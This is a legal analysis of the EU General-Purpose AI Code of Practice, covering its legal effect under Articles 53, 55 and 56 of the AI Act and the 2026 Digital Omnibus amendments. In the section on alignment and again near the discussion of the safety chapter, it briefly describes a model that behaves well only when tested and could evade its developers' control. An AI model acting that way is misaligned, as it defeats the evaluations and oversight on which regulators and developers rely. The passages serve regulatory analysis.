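# The legal effect of signing the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

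## What the AI Act requires of general-purpose AI providers, and what the code is

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that describes how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it in a process run by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025. A company that signs can point to the code when the regulator asks how it complies with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the list the Commission keeps in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

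As an EU regulation, the AI Act (2024/1689) binds companies directly, without national legislation. In July 2026 Parliament and the member states amended it, including its article on codes of practice, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the whole Act with those changes marked. Commentary from before July 2026 can be wrong about the code, because it describes a power of approval that the Commission no longer has.

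### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act deals separately with AI systems, such as chatbots, and AI models, such as the trained network that produces a chatbot's answers. Many other companies may use the same model in their products. Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release.

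The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether paid or free. The company can be based anywhere, but a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing its model on the market. The representative must verify that the provider has fulfilled its duties, and must give up the mandate and inform the AI Office if it has reason to think otherwise. Providers of free and open-source models do not need a representative unless their models present systemic risk.

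Providers of a much smaller group of models, those with systemic risk, have extra duties. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the models.

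That last definition shifts whenever the leading models improve, which would make it awkward to apply alone. Article 51 therefore also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria, and it can change the threshold as hardware and training methods improve.

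### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. As Osborne Clarke reproduce it, its main paragraph contains four duties:

- to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and to hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- to give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
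- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the statements by which rightsholders reserve their works from data mining;
- to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two of these obligations if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must meet all of the obligations.

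Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model using protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. It must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity. An explanatory recital to the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, puts particular emphasis on evaluating a model before it first reaches the market.

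Article 55 states these duties in general terms. It doesn't list tests that a model must pass or set a limit on how much risk may remain after mitigation. The only standard it sets for cybersecurity is that protection be "adequate". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but there is no settled way to estimate the probability of a harm that has never happened. A company reading only the articles would know what kinds of work it had to do but would have to guess how much would satisfy a regulator.

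### Who supervises, and why the Act leaves the detail to others

The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. The AI Office is legally a function of the Commission, not an independent agency, and Article 3 provides that every reference to it in the Act means the Commission. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can also alert the Commission to a model that may warrant designation.

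The AI Board has one representative from each member state, as the European Commission's *Article 65* sets out. The Commission describes it as an advisory body chaired by a member state, with the AI Office as its secretariat. Its main role for the code is to advise on whether the text covers what it should, and the Commission has to publish that assessment.

The broad wording of the duties follows a practice in EU product law. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, classes the AI Act as product-safety legislation, which relies heavily on harmonised standards. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The legislature sets the result a product must achieve, and engineers work out the methods in a standard, which is far easier to revise than a statute. This is useful for AI because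 evaluation techniques can go out of date within a year or two.

No such standard for general-purpose models was ready. The duties were due to apply in August 2025, but Marcelin and Apraxine (2025), in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, expected standards only "in a few years". The code covers this interval, since the Act allows providers to rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard appears. *Recital 117*, as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, calls such codes "a central tool" for compliance. According to the European Commission's *Recital 116*, wide consultation should ensure that codes reflect the state of the art, and the codes should focus on specific measures for assessing and mitigating risk.

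Copyright is one example of how the code turns a broad duty into specific steps. The Act requires providers to have a copyright policy. Marcelin and Apraxine recount that rightsholders wanted the code to prescribe strict technical measures, while providers wanted more freedom. Under the final text, signatories use web crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated visitors may read, and they also respect other suitable machine-readable signals. Rightsholders objected that robots.txt was not built for this purpose and gives them too few options, though they had not agreed on a replacement. Delegating the detail to the code moved the political disagreement from the legislature to the drafting groups.

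### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office invited participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, and opened the process on 30 September with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people, according to the European Commission's early page on the drafting, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the four groups that divided the work. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk: how to identify and assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how to reduce it through company governance.

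The AI Office chose outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the groups and draft the code. The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, who presented the third draft as Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Model providers attended the general meetings and also had separate workshops with the chairs, because they would have to apply the code. By the end, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

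The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. None of them satisfied the stakeholders, in Marcelin and Apraxine's account, and the experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. They delivered the fourth and final version in July, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced. It contains 40 measures in three chapters:

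- **Transparency**, for all providers, which includes a standard form for documenting a model.
- **Copyright**, also for all providers, on the policy that Article 53 demands.
- **Safety and Security**, for the few providers whose models present systemic risk, on how to manage that risk.

Some technology companies complained that certain measures in the code went beyond the Act, while others thought the final text was an improvement. Civil society groups acknowledged progress but remained dissatisfied. In response to the companies' complaint, the Commission says the code "does not impose obligations". The binding duties are in the Act, and the code describes one way of meeting them.

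### When the duties began to apply

The duties came first, followed a year later by the power to enforce them and a year after that by the deadline for older models. The most recent entry below comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the regulator.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
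| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | European Union |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission receives the final code | European Commission |
| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the AI Board publish their assessment of the code | Marcelin and Apraxine |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 start to apply to newly marketed models | European Commission |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force | European Union |
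| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the duties, including with fines | European Commission |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends providers its first formal requests for information | Mätzler |
| 2 August 2027 | Models marketed before 2 August 2025 must comply | European Commission |

From August 2025 to August 2026, the AI Office could not fine the provider of a new model for breaking the law. Mätzler remembers the supervision of that year as very cooperative. The 2027 date gives no extra time for new models, so it matters less to frontier companies, which release them every few months.

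### Alignment, and what a signature might change

A model is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is testing it. That last condition is hard to verify because a test can only show how a model behaves during the test. A model that has learned to behave well only when tested may produce the same results as one that behaves well everywhere.

None of the 70 definitions in Article 3, as amended, covers alignment. The Act addresses it through the concept of systemic risk. *Recital 110* lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention, alongside chemical and biological weapons and offensive hacking. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. These providers therefore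 have a legal duty to assess and mitigate a risk that they cannot rule out with present methods.

The Commission has told companies that signing the code brings a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other routes. But in recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the legislature described codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and added that they give no presumption of conformity, the legal advantage that comes with following a harmonised standard. Both descriptions can be accurate, but they would lead a company's lawyers to expect different things when the AI Office opens a case. Those expectations differ most for a signatory that has followed the best available practice throughout and still cannot prove that its model is aligned.

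## Relying on the code compared with a presumption of conformity

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act set the legal effect of the code. Article 53(4) covers the duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models, and Article 55(2) uses almost identical wording for the extra duties that apply to models with systemic risk. Each has three sentences, and each sentence gives a different way to show compliance: the code, a harmonised standard, or another method that the Commission finds adequate. The choice matters most when the AI Office doubts a provider's compliance and one of them has to prove its case.

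### The three routes in the text

In the amended Act, as Osborne Clarke print it, the opening sentence states that providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". The code is a means of demonstrating compliance with the Act's own duties, so a signatory could in principle follow the code and still break the law.

Signatories can rely on the code only for the four general duties in Article 53(1) and the four systemic-risk duties in Article 55(1). They can't use it to show that they have met the duty to cooperate with the Commission in Article 53(3) or the duty to appoint an EU representative in Article 54. The law firm Crowell's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) points out that the code also leaves out one of the Article 53(1) duties, the public summary of training content, for which the AI Office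 has a separate template.

The code is similarly limited on copyright. Its copyright chapter helps a provider show that it has the copyright policy the Act requires, but the chapter's measures "do not affect compliance with Union law on copyright", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A provider with an exemplary policy can still infringe copyright, and following the code would not be a defence.

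Under the middle sentence, compliance with a European harmonised standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity", to the extent that the standard covers the relevant duty. The legislature used a much stronger verb here than in the sentence on codes.

The last sentence requires all other providers to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It is poorly drafted. It applies to providers who do not adhere to a code "or" do not comply with a standard. Read literally, that covers every current signatory, because there is no standard to comply with. The opening sentence would then be pointless, so the last sentence must cover only providers who do neither. It also still refers to an "approved" code of practice, although the Digital Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to approve one.

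### How a presumption of conformity works

A presumption of conformity is a rule about evidence. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards explains that a product which complies with a harmonised standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal counts as satisfying the legal requirements, and public authorities bear the burden of disproving it. For instance, a toy maker who follows the relevant standard on small parts does not have to prove separately that the toy is safe for a toddler, and an inspector who believes it is unsafe has to show why.

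According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a standard creates this effect when the Commission cites it, and publication by a standards body is not enough. The paper describes a process that begins with a request from the Commission, which names the legal provisions that need support. The drafters then label each clause as normative (a requirement) or informative, to show which clauses count towards the presumption. The Z annex maps those requirements to specific provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise the annex. The Commission also reviews the finished standard before citing it.

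This means a company can follow a respected standard and still get no presumption of conformity. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 helps companies set up a management system for AI, but the Commission considers that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires. It has therefore asked for a new European standard on the subject.

The presumption applies only to the provisions that the standard covers, and it doesn't remove the duty to comply with them. An authority can rebut it by showing that the provider did not follow the standard or that the standard does not cover the requirement in dispute. Even if the provider followed a standard that covers the requirement, the authority can still prove that the product does not comply with the law. If the standard itself is at fault, the EU's general law on standardisation (Regulation 1025/2012)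 allows a member state or the European Parliament to object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the standard's citation in the EU's Official Journal.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* calls this shift in the burden of proof decisive for AI, because the Act states its obligations as outcomes and processes and does not specify a compliant design. That seems right. Whether cybersecurity is "adequate" is much more open to dispute than whether a cable can withstand a certain voltage, and the party with the burden of proof loses if the dispute cannot be resolved either way.

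### What reliance on the code gives instead

The clearest official statement on the code's effect is in recital 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament and the Council explain there that they removed the power to approve codes because codes have "limited legal effect" and carry no presumption of conformity, so a formal act of approval was not strictly needed. They add that providers should be able to rely on a code that has been through the Act's adequacy assessment. For models with systemic risk, the recital refers to Article 54(2), but this must be a slip for Article 55(2), since Article 54(2) concerns the mandate of EU representatives.

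Recital 41 is consistent with the articles, which mention the presumption of conformity only in connection with standards. Recitals explain a law and do not bind anyone by themselves, so recital 41 could not have taken away a presumption if the articles had given one to codes.

The code's own objectives describe it as a guiding document for demonstrating compliance, "while recognising that adherence to the Code does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Crowell inferred from this clause that the code offers no legal certainty, but the clause is weaker than recital 41. The clause rules out immunity for signatories but leaves room for a presumption of conformity, because a presumption that an authority can rebut isn't conclusive evidence either. The case against a presumption therefore has to rest on the wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), with recital 41 in support.

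Any company can submit any document to a regulator, so the right to "rely on" the code must give signatories something more, or the legislature would have had no reason to create it. The most plausible benefit is that a signatory does not have to justify its choice of measures. The AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment of the code in August 2025, so the regulator already knows and has judged the measures in it, and a signatory mainly has to show that it carried them out. A provider that uses alternative means also has to persuade the Commission that it chose the right measures.

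Relying on the code gives providers a real advantage, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, because the AI Office can still decide whether the measures were enough in a particular case. The code's objectives include enabling the AI Office to assess the compliance of providers who rely on it. Codes of conduct have much the same status under EU data protection law, where a company can use them as one element in demonstrating compliance.

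### A doubtful evaluation under each route

Suppose a provider tests whether its new model can break into computer networks and concludes that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office suspects that the testers never connected the model to the software tools a real attacker would use, and that the results therefore understate what the model can do. The relevant duty, in Article 55(1)(a), is to evaluate the model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art.

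No harmonised standard exists for this duty. If one did, it might have a clause on testing for offensive hacking and an annex linking that clause to Article 55(1)(a). Once the Commission had cited the standard in the Official Journal, a provider could produce test records showing that it followed the clause, and would not need to argue that the clause is good enough. The AI Office would have to prove that the testers departed from the clause, that the clause does not extend to models working with tools, or that the evaluation fell short of the Act despite following the clause. If the evidence were inconclusive, the provider would win.

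Under the code, the signatory cites the safety chapter's third commitment, which is to analyse each systemic risk, partly through model evaluations. It also cites the report on the model that it gave the AI Office before release. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the code requires evaluations to bring out what a model can do in practice, including when developers build it into larger systems with tools. If the testers left the tools out, the signatory has probably not followed the code, and its signature does not help it. The signatory has good evidence if they included the tools.

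The AI Office may still question that evidence. For example, if outside researchers got the same model to carry out attacks that the provider's testers never saw, the Office can weigh those results against the signatory's adherence to the code and conclude that the evaluation was below the state of the art. Because it had judged the code adequate, it would have to explain this conclusion to the signatory, but it would not have to rebut a presumption of conformity.

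Suppose a provider relying on alternative adequate means evaluates its model by paying a security firm to spend a month attacking networks with the model's help. The provider has to show what the firm did and why a month of this work amounts to state-of-the-art evaluation. If the Commission remains unpersuaded on either point, the provider has not demonstrated adequate means. The AI Office can therefore reject the method even if it finds no fault in how the firm carried it out.

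The outcome under the code is hardest to predict when the evidence is inconclusive. Article 55(2) refers to the provider demonstrating compliance, which suggests that doubt counts against the signatory. But an authority that wants to punish a company normally has to prove the infringement, as the EU's courts have long required in competition cases. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these duties only since August 2026, so the courts have had little opportunity to reconcile the two principles.

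### The claim that the code gives a presumption

Some lawyers and researchers still describe the code as if it had the effect of a standard. Gardhouse and colleagues, in a paper on how the Act applies to AI agents, write that compliance with the code "provides a presumption of conformity with the corresponding AI Act requirements". LexisNexis' *EU General-Purpose AI Draft Code* (2024) made a similar claim about codes of practice when the first draft appeared.

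The claim that following the code gives providers a presumption of conformity is hard to reconcile with the Act. If following the code did this, the sentence granting the presumption for standards would give providers no legal reason to move from the code to a standard. The European Commission reads the Act the same way. Its FAQ treats codes and standards as similar practical tools, but describes the presumption as an added benefit "unique to harmonised standards".

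The law firm Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) was published before the Digital Omnibus, when the Commission could still have approved the code and given it "general validity" throughout the EU. Covington expected that even with this approval, the code would only be a means of demonstrating compliance and would not create a presumption of conformity. The claim that it creates one was therefore already doubtful under the original Act, so one cannot defend it by pointing to the later change in the law.

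Gardhouse and colleagues know about the amendments, since their paper cites the Digital Omnibus on other points, such as the duties of companies that build on a general-purpose model. But recital 41 of that regulation contradicts their sentence on the code, for which they give no source. Their next sentence, on providers' freedom to choose other routes, has a footnote to the chapter on Article 56 in a new legal commentary on the Act.

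*Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) describes the commentary as the first scholarly one to deal exclusively with the Act's provisions on general-purpose models. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, said at the launch that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". That is certainly true of parts of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), including the stray "approved" and the phrase about the publication of a standard, but it is much harder to say of the presumption of conformity.

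The error also matters for the wider argument of Gardhouse and colleagues, who worry that the Act leaves too much to industry through standards and codes that companies help to shape. A presumption of conformity would make that worse, because the AI Office would have to prove that a signatory was breaking the Act even though it had followed the code. Without that presumption, the Office is freer to question a signatory's work than they imply.

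### How much the difference matters in practice

The difference between relying on the code and having a presumption of conformity arguably matters little in practice. No provider of a general-purpose model has a presumption today, because no standard exists that would give one, so a signatory is at no disadvantage to its competitors. Competitors that don't sign must show alternative adequate means of compliance, which is harder.

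A standard also might not change what the parties argue about. The Act's duties are open-ended, so a standard for them would probably prescribe processes, as the code does. In the hacking example, the dispute about the missing tools would depend on the same test records under either one. The burden of proof decides a case only when the evidence is inconclusive, and a regulator with access to a provider's documents will often be able to find enough evidence to settle the matter.

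Signatories also have some protection because the Commission both assesses the code and enforces the Act. If it penalised a company that had faithfully carried out measures it considers adequate, it would have to justify the penalty to the company and perhaps to a court, and it would give other providers a reason not to sign. EU law also protects expectations that a public authority creates by giving precise assurances, but a signatory would struggle to rely on this after accepting a code under which adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

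This reply is convincing for much of a provider's work. The transparency chapter comes with a standard documentation form. If the AI Office thinks an entry is wrong, both sides can usually check it against the provider's records, so the form's legal status will hardly ever decide the matter.

This argument is less convincing for the safety chapter. Neither the provider nor the AI Office may be able to tell whether a model would evade its developers' control in circumstances that no test has reproduced. The Office might point to worrying behaviour in a few experiments, and the provider to thousands of uneventful ones. A presumption of conformity would protect the provider against this doubt, but relying on the code does not clearly do so. A frontier company would most want to know its legal position in these cases.

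### Until a harmonised standard is published

The right to rely on the code is temporary, though it will probably last for years. Article 40 of the original Act, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, already extends the presumption to standards for general-purpose models. It also requires the Commission to ask for standards "without undue delay", but adds "as applicable" for the duties of general-purpose providers, which may give the Commission some freedom over timing.

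The Commission seems to have used it. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which attaches a short legal analysis to a safety test for AI agents, notes that there had been no request for such standards by May 2026. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is holding back to test the code first. This makes some sense, because a standard written now could lock in evaluation methods that are still changing quickly. In the meantime, however, providers have no presumption of conformity to rely on.

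The standards now in preparation are for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The ten areas in the Commission's request for standards, from data quality to human oversight, all concern AI systems or their providers. So a company cannot use one of these standards to gain a presumption of conformity with its duties under Article 55.

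Their progress gives some idea of how long a standard for models might take. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies, set up a joint committee for AI in June 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* describes a six-step process that includes drafting, an enquiry and a formal vote. The work fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures, which included having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026, more than five years after the committee began, and the Commission's review comes after that.

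In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the Council postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, citing the late arrival of standards as one reason (recital 40). They did not postpone the duties of providers of general-purpose models, who have had to comply without any standard since August 2025. Unless a standard for these models arrives much faster than those for high-risk systems, the code will remain the main route to compliance for several years.

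Signatories can rely on the code until a standard is published, but "published" could mean either that the standards bodies have released it or that the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal. Months may pass between the two. If release were enough, signatories could lose the right to rely on the code before anyone could claim a presumption of conformity under the standard. Citation is the more sensible reading, because the standard has no legal effect until then.

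A standard might also cover only some of the duties. A standard on cybersecurity would be "a harmonised standard", but it would be strange if its publication stopped signatories from relying on the code for incident reporting. The presumption applies only to the duties that a standard covers, and the right to rely on the code ought to end only for those duties. Article 56(8) supports this reading. Under it, the AI Office is to encourage the adaptation of codes "in light of emerging standards", which would make little sense if the first standard on any subject displaced the whole code.

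For the duties that a new standard covered, a signatory could adopt the standard, which would still be voluntary, and gain the presumption of conformity. If it kept to the code instead, it would apparently have to defend the code's measures as alternative adequate means of compliance, and its best argument would be the Commission's earlier assessment of the code.

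## How the Commission judges the code, and what follows if it is inadequate

The Commission and the AI Board each published a favourable assessment of the code on 1 August 2025, the Commission's as Opinion C(2025) 5361. This was three weeks after the thirteen outside experts who wrote the code delivered the final text, and one day before the duties in Articles 53 and 55 began to apply. Without these assessments, signatories would be relying on a document that no authority had endorsed.

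### How the assessment works

Article 56(6), which the Digital Omnibus rewrote in July 2026, sets out the procedure. The Board gives an opinion on the code, and the Commission must take "utmost account" of that opinion. In EU telecoms law, the same phrase allows an authority to depart from advice if it explains why. The Commission then assesses whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. Afterwards, the Commission and the Board monitor whether signatories achieve the code's objectives.

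Article 56 of the EU AI Act sets the criteria. A code should cover at least four subjects: keeping technical documentation up to date, the level of detail in the summary of training content, identifying systemic risks and their sources, and the procedures for assessing and managing those risks. It should also have clear objectives, measures that achieve them, and regular reports to the AI Office. But the AI Office and the Board need only "aim to ensure" all this, so a code can fall short on one point and still pass. For example, the Commission accepted the General-Purpose AI Code even though it leaves the training summary to a separate template.

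Coverage is a fairly modest test, because a code could have a measure for every duty and some of those measures could still prove too weak for a particular model. The amended Article 50(7), which concerns a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, sets a more demanding test. Under it, the Commission must assess whether adherence to the code "is adequate to ensure compliance" with the Act. The two tests appear next to each other in the Digital Omnibus, so the difference may be deliberate, although these provisions are drafted too carelessly for one word to be strong evidence of that. If it is deliberate, a favourable assessment does less for a company that signs the general-purpose code than for one that signs the labelling code.

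### What the Commission and the Board concluded

According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission found that the code "adequately covers" both articles. It considered the code's objectives clear and consistent with the Act, and valued the practical tools, such as the documentation form and the appendices on types of systemic risk and ways to reduce them.

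The Commission matched commitments in the safety chapter to individual duties. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* lists serious-incident reporting under Article 55(1)(c), cybersecurity under Article 55(1)(d), and testing under Article 55(1) more generally. The chapter's evaluations include adversarial testing and simulations. They must be reproducible, and signatories use the results to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

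These findings concern the design of the process. The Commission could reach them without deciding whether today's evaluations can detect a model that behaves well only during tests. A signatory therefore cannot cite the opinion as evidence that its evaluations would have caught such a model.

The Commission's one reservation was that the code contains no formal key performance indicators, which are agreed measures of whether signatories are achieving its objectives. CADE reports that the Commission considered the reporting commitments adequate for now, especially those on systemic risk. It encouraged performance metrics and more reporting in later versions, according to BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (2025). Article 56(6) obliges the Commission to evaluate whether signatories achieve the code's objectives, and without indicators it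 has to rely largely on what they report about themselves.

The Board reached the same conclusion, and the European Commission publishes its assessment as a separate document. The minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) record that members had welcomed the third draft that March, but that several had asked for national governments to be consulted more.

Neither assessment is permanent. The European Commission has promised that the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due no later than the summer of 2027. New technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could prompt an update sooner. Signatories would have to sign the updated code, and the Commission would have to assess it, because the 2025 opinion covers only the 2025 text. The Commission can also change its assessment of the 2025 text.

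### The lost power to approve a code

The Digital Omnibus changed both who judges a code and what the Commission can do with a good one.

| | Original Article 56(6) | Article 56(6) since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the code | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission, taking utmost account of the Board's opinion |
| Who monitors progress | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission and the Board |
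| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the Board | The Commission |
| Approval by implementing act | Possible, with "general validity within the Union" | Not possible |

Naming the Commission instead of the AI Office makes little difference, since the AI Office is legally part of the Commission. The change to the Board's role matters more, because the original text had no rule for cases where the Board thought a code inadequate and the AI Office disagreed. Now the Commission's view prevails.

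Member states also lost a vote, because no committee of national representatives votes on an adequacy assessment. The AI Act prescribed approving a code through an implementing act, which is a binding measure by which the Commission sets uniform conditions for applying a law. Under that procedure, a committee of national representatives could block the measure by a qualified majority.

The Act never defined general validity, and the Commission lost the power to grant it before doing so. Article 53(4) lets providers outside "an approved code" show alternative adequate means of compliance. This is hard to reconcile with the broadest interpretation of general validity, under which approval would have made the code the only accepted way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had not signed. If approval had ruled out alternatives, nobody could have used the option in Article 53(4).

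The legal scholar Martin Ebers expected approval of the code to bring a presumption of conformity (*When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, Verfassungsblog, 2025). The Act grants this presumption only for harmonised standards.

The phrase "general validity" probably comes from EU data protection law, which allows the Commission to give a code of conduct general validity. This extends a code approved by a national authority to the whole Union. Under the AI Act, the Commission itself supervises the providers of general-purpose models, so there were no national approvals to extend.

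Formal approval would mostly have added stability. An implementing act would have bound the Commission until it repealed the act, which would have required another committee vote. The Commission can revise an opinion without one. This is a small loss for signatories, and the labelling code suggests that the market can do without formal approval. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a note from a Portuguese law firm, describes that code as "recognised throughout the Union" based on a Commission opinion of 8 July 2026 and the Board's endorsement the next day.

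### Codes that are still called "approved"

The Digital Omnibus abolished the approval of codes by implementing act but left the word "approved" in Articles 53(4), 55(2) and 89(1). Article 89(1) allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes of practice. If "approved" still meant approved by implementing act, no code could qualify. Signatories would have to show alternative adequate means of compliance despite having signed, and the AI Office would have no approved code to monitor. That reading would deprive all three provisions of their effect, a result the EU's courts try to avoid.

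The provisions make sense if "approved code" means a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, under which providers are expected to rely on codes "assessed as adequate", supports this reading. Some lawyers were already using "approve" loosely in 2025. In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss told clients that the Commission and member states still had to approve the code, which fairly describes the two assessments that followed.

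Ebers thought that the code would take effect only through an implementing act. If he had been right, signatories would have had nothing to rely on during the code's first year, even though the Commission was telling them that they could rely on the code.

### Common rules in place of a code

Article 56(9) lets the Commission set "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act if a code cannot be completed by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office has assessed the code and found it inadequate. The committee of national representatives still votes on such an act.

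The experts finished the code in July 2025, so the Commission can no longer impose common rules on the ground that there is no code. Whether it can still impose them because the code is inadequate depends on whether the deadline "by 2 August 2025" applies to that ground too. A provider that wanted to resist common rules would argue that it does. The paragraph opens by requiring codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, which left three months for an assessment before the duties applied. On this reading, common rules were an emergency measure for the launch of the regime, and the power to impose them has expired.

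The wording, however, suggests that the Commission can still replace an inadequate code, because a second "if" introduces inadequacy as a separate condition with no date attached. The article's purpose also supports this reading. The Commission must keep monitoring the code, and this would achieve much less if it could not replace a code that had become inadequate. When the legislature rewrote paragraph 6 in July 2026, it also kept paragraph 9, which refers to paragraph 6. That would be strange if the power had already lapsed, but it may have been an oversight, as the legislature also overlooked the word "approved" three times.

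The better view is that the Commission can still use its power in Article 56(9) against an inadequate code. Article 50(7) gives it a similar power over the labelling code, with no date, but that does not show that the power in Article 56(9) has lapsed. Article 50 never set a deadline for finishing a code, so it had no date to include, whether or not the legislature wanted the power to last.

Article 56(9) also still names the AI Office as the body that finds a code inadequate, while paragraph 6 now assigns the assessment to the Commission. The inconsistency is harmless because Article 3(47) provides that references to the AI Office mean the Commission. But because paragraph 9 refers to paragraph 6, the Commission must consider the Board's opinion before it declares a code inadequate, whereas the original paragraph 9 left that finding to the AI Office alone.

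Common rules would bind every provider, including those that never signed the code. It is unclear whether a company could depart from them by showing that its own method was equally good. Article 41 settles this question for "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Companies that follow them gain a presumption of conformity, and others must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent. Article 56(9) has no such provisions, so the Commission would probably have to address the point in the rules.

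The Commission also doesn't have to adopt common rules. If it found the code inadequate and did nothing more, every provider would need alternative adequate means of compliance until there was a better code or a standard.

### What a signatory would lose

If the Commission found the code inadequate, signatories would still have the same duties, because those come from the Act. They would, however, lose an easier way of proving that they meet them. The Commission has told signatories that enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to the code, but that promise refers to "a Code assessed as adequate". Without that assessment, signatories would have to show that their measures comply with the Act, as companies that have not signed already do.

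The signatory could try one technical argument, that any finished code is enough because the opening sentence of Article 53(4) allows providers to rely on codes of practice without mentioning approval or adequacy. Recital 41 weighs against this. Even if the argument succeeded, the signatory would gain little, since the Commission would have just published its reasons for thinking that the code fails to cover some duty.

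A finding of inadequacy might affect only part of the code. If the Commission decided that the measures on cybersecurity were out of date, it would have no reason to doubt the documentation form. The Commission already treats the chapters separately. The AI company xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the Commission expects the company to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

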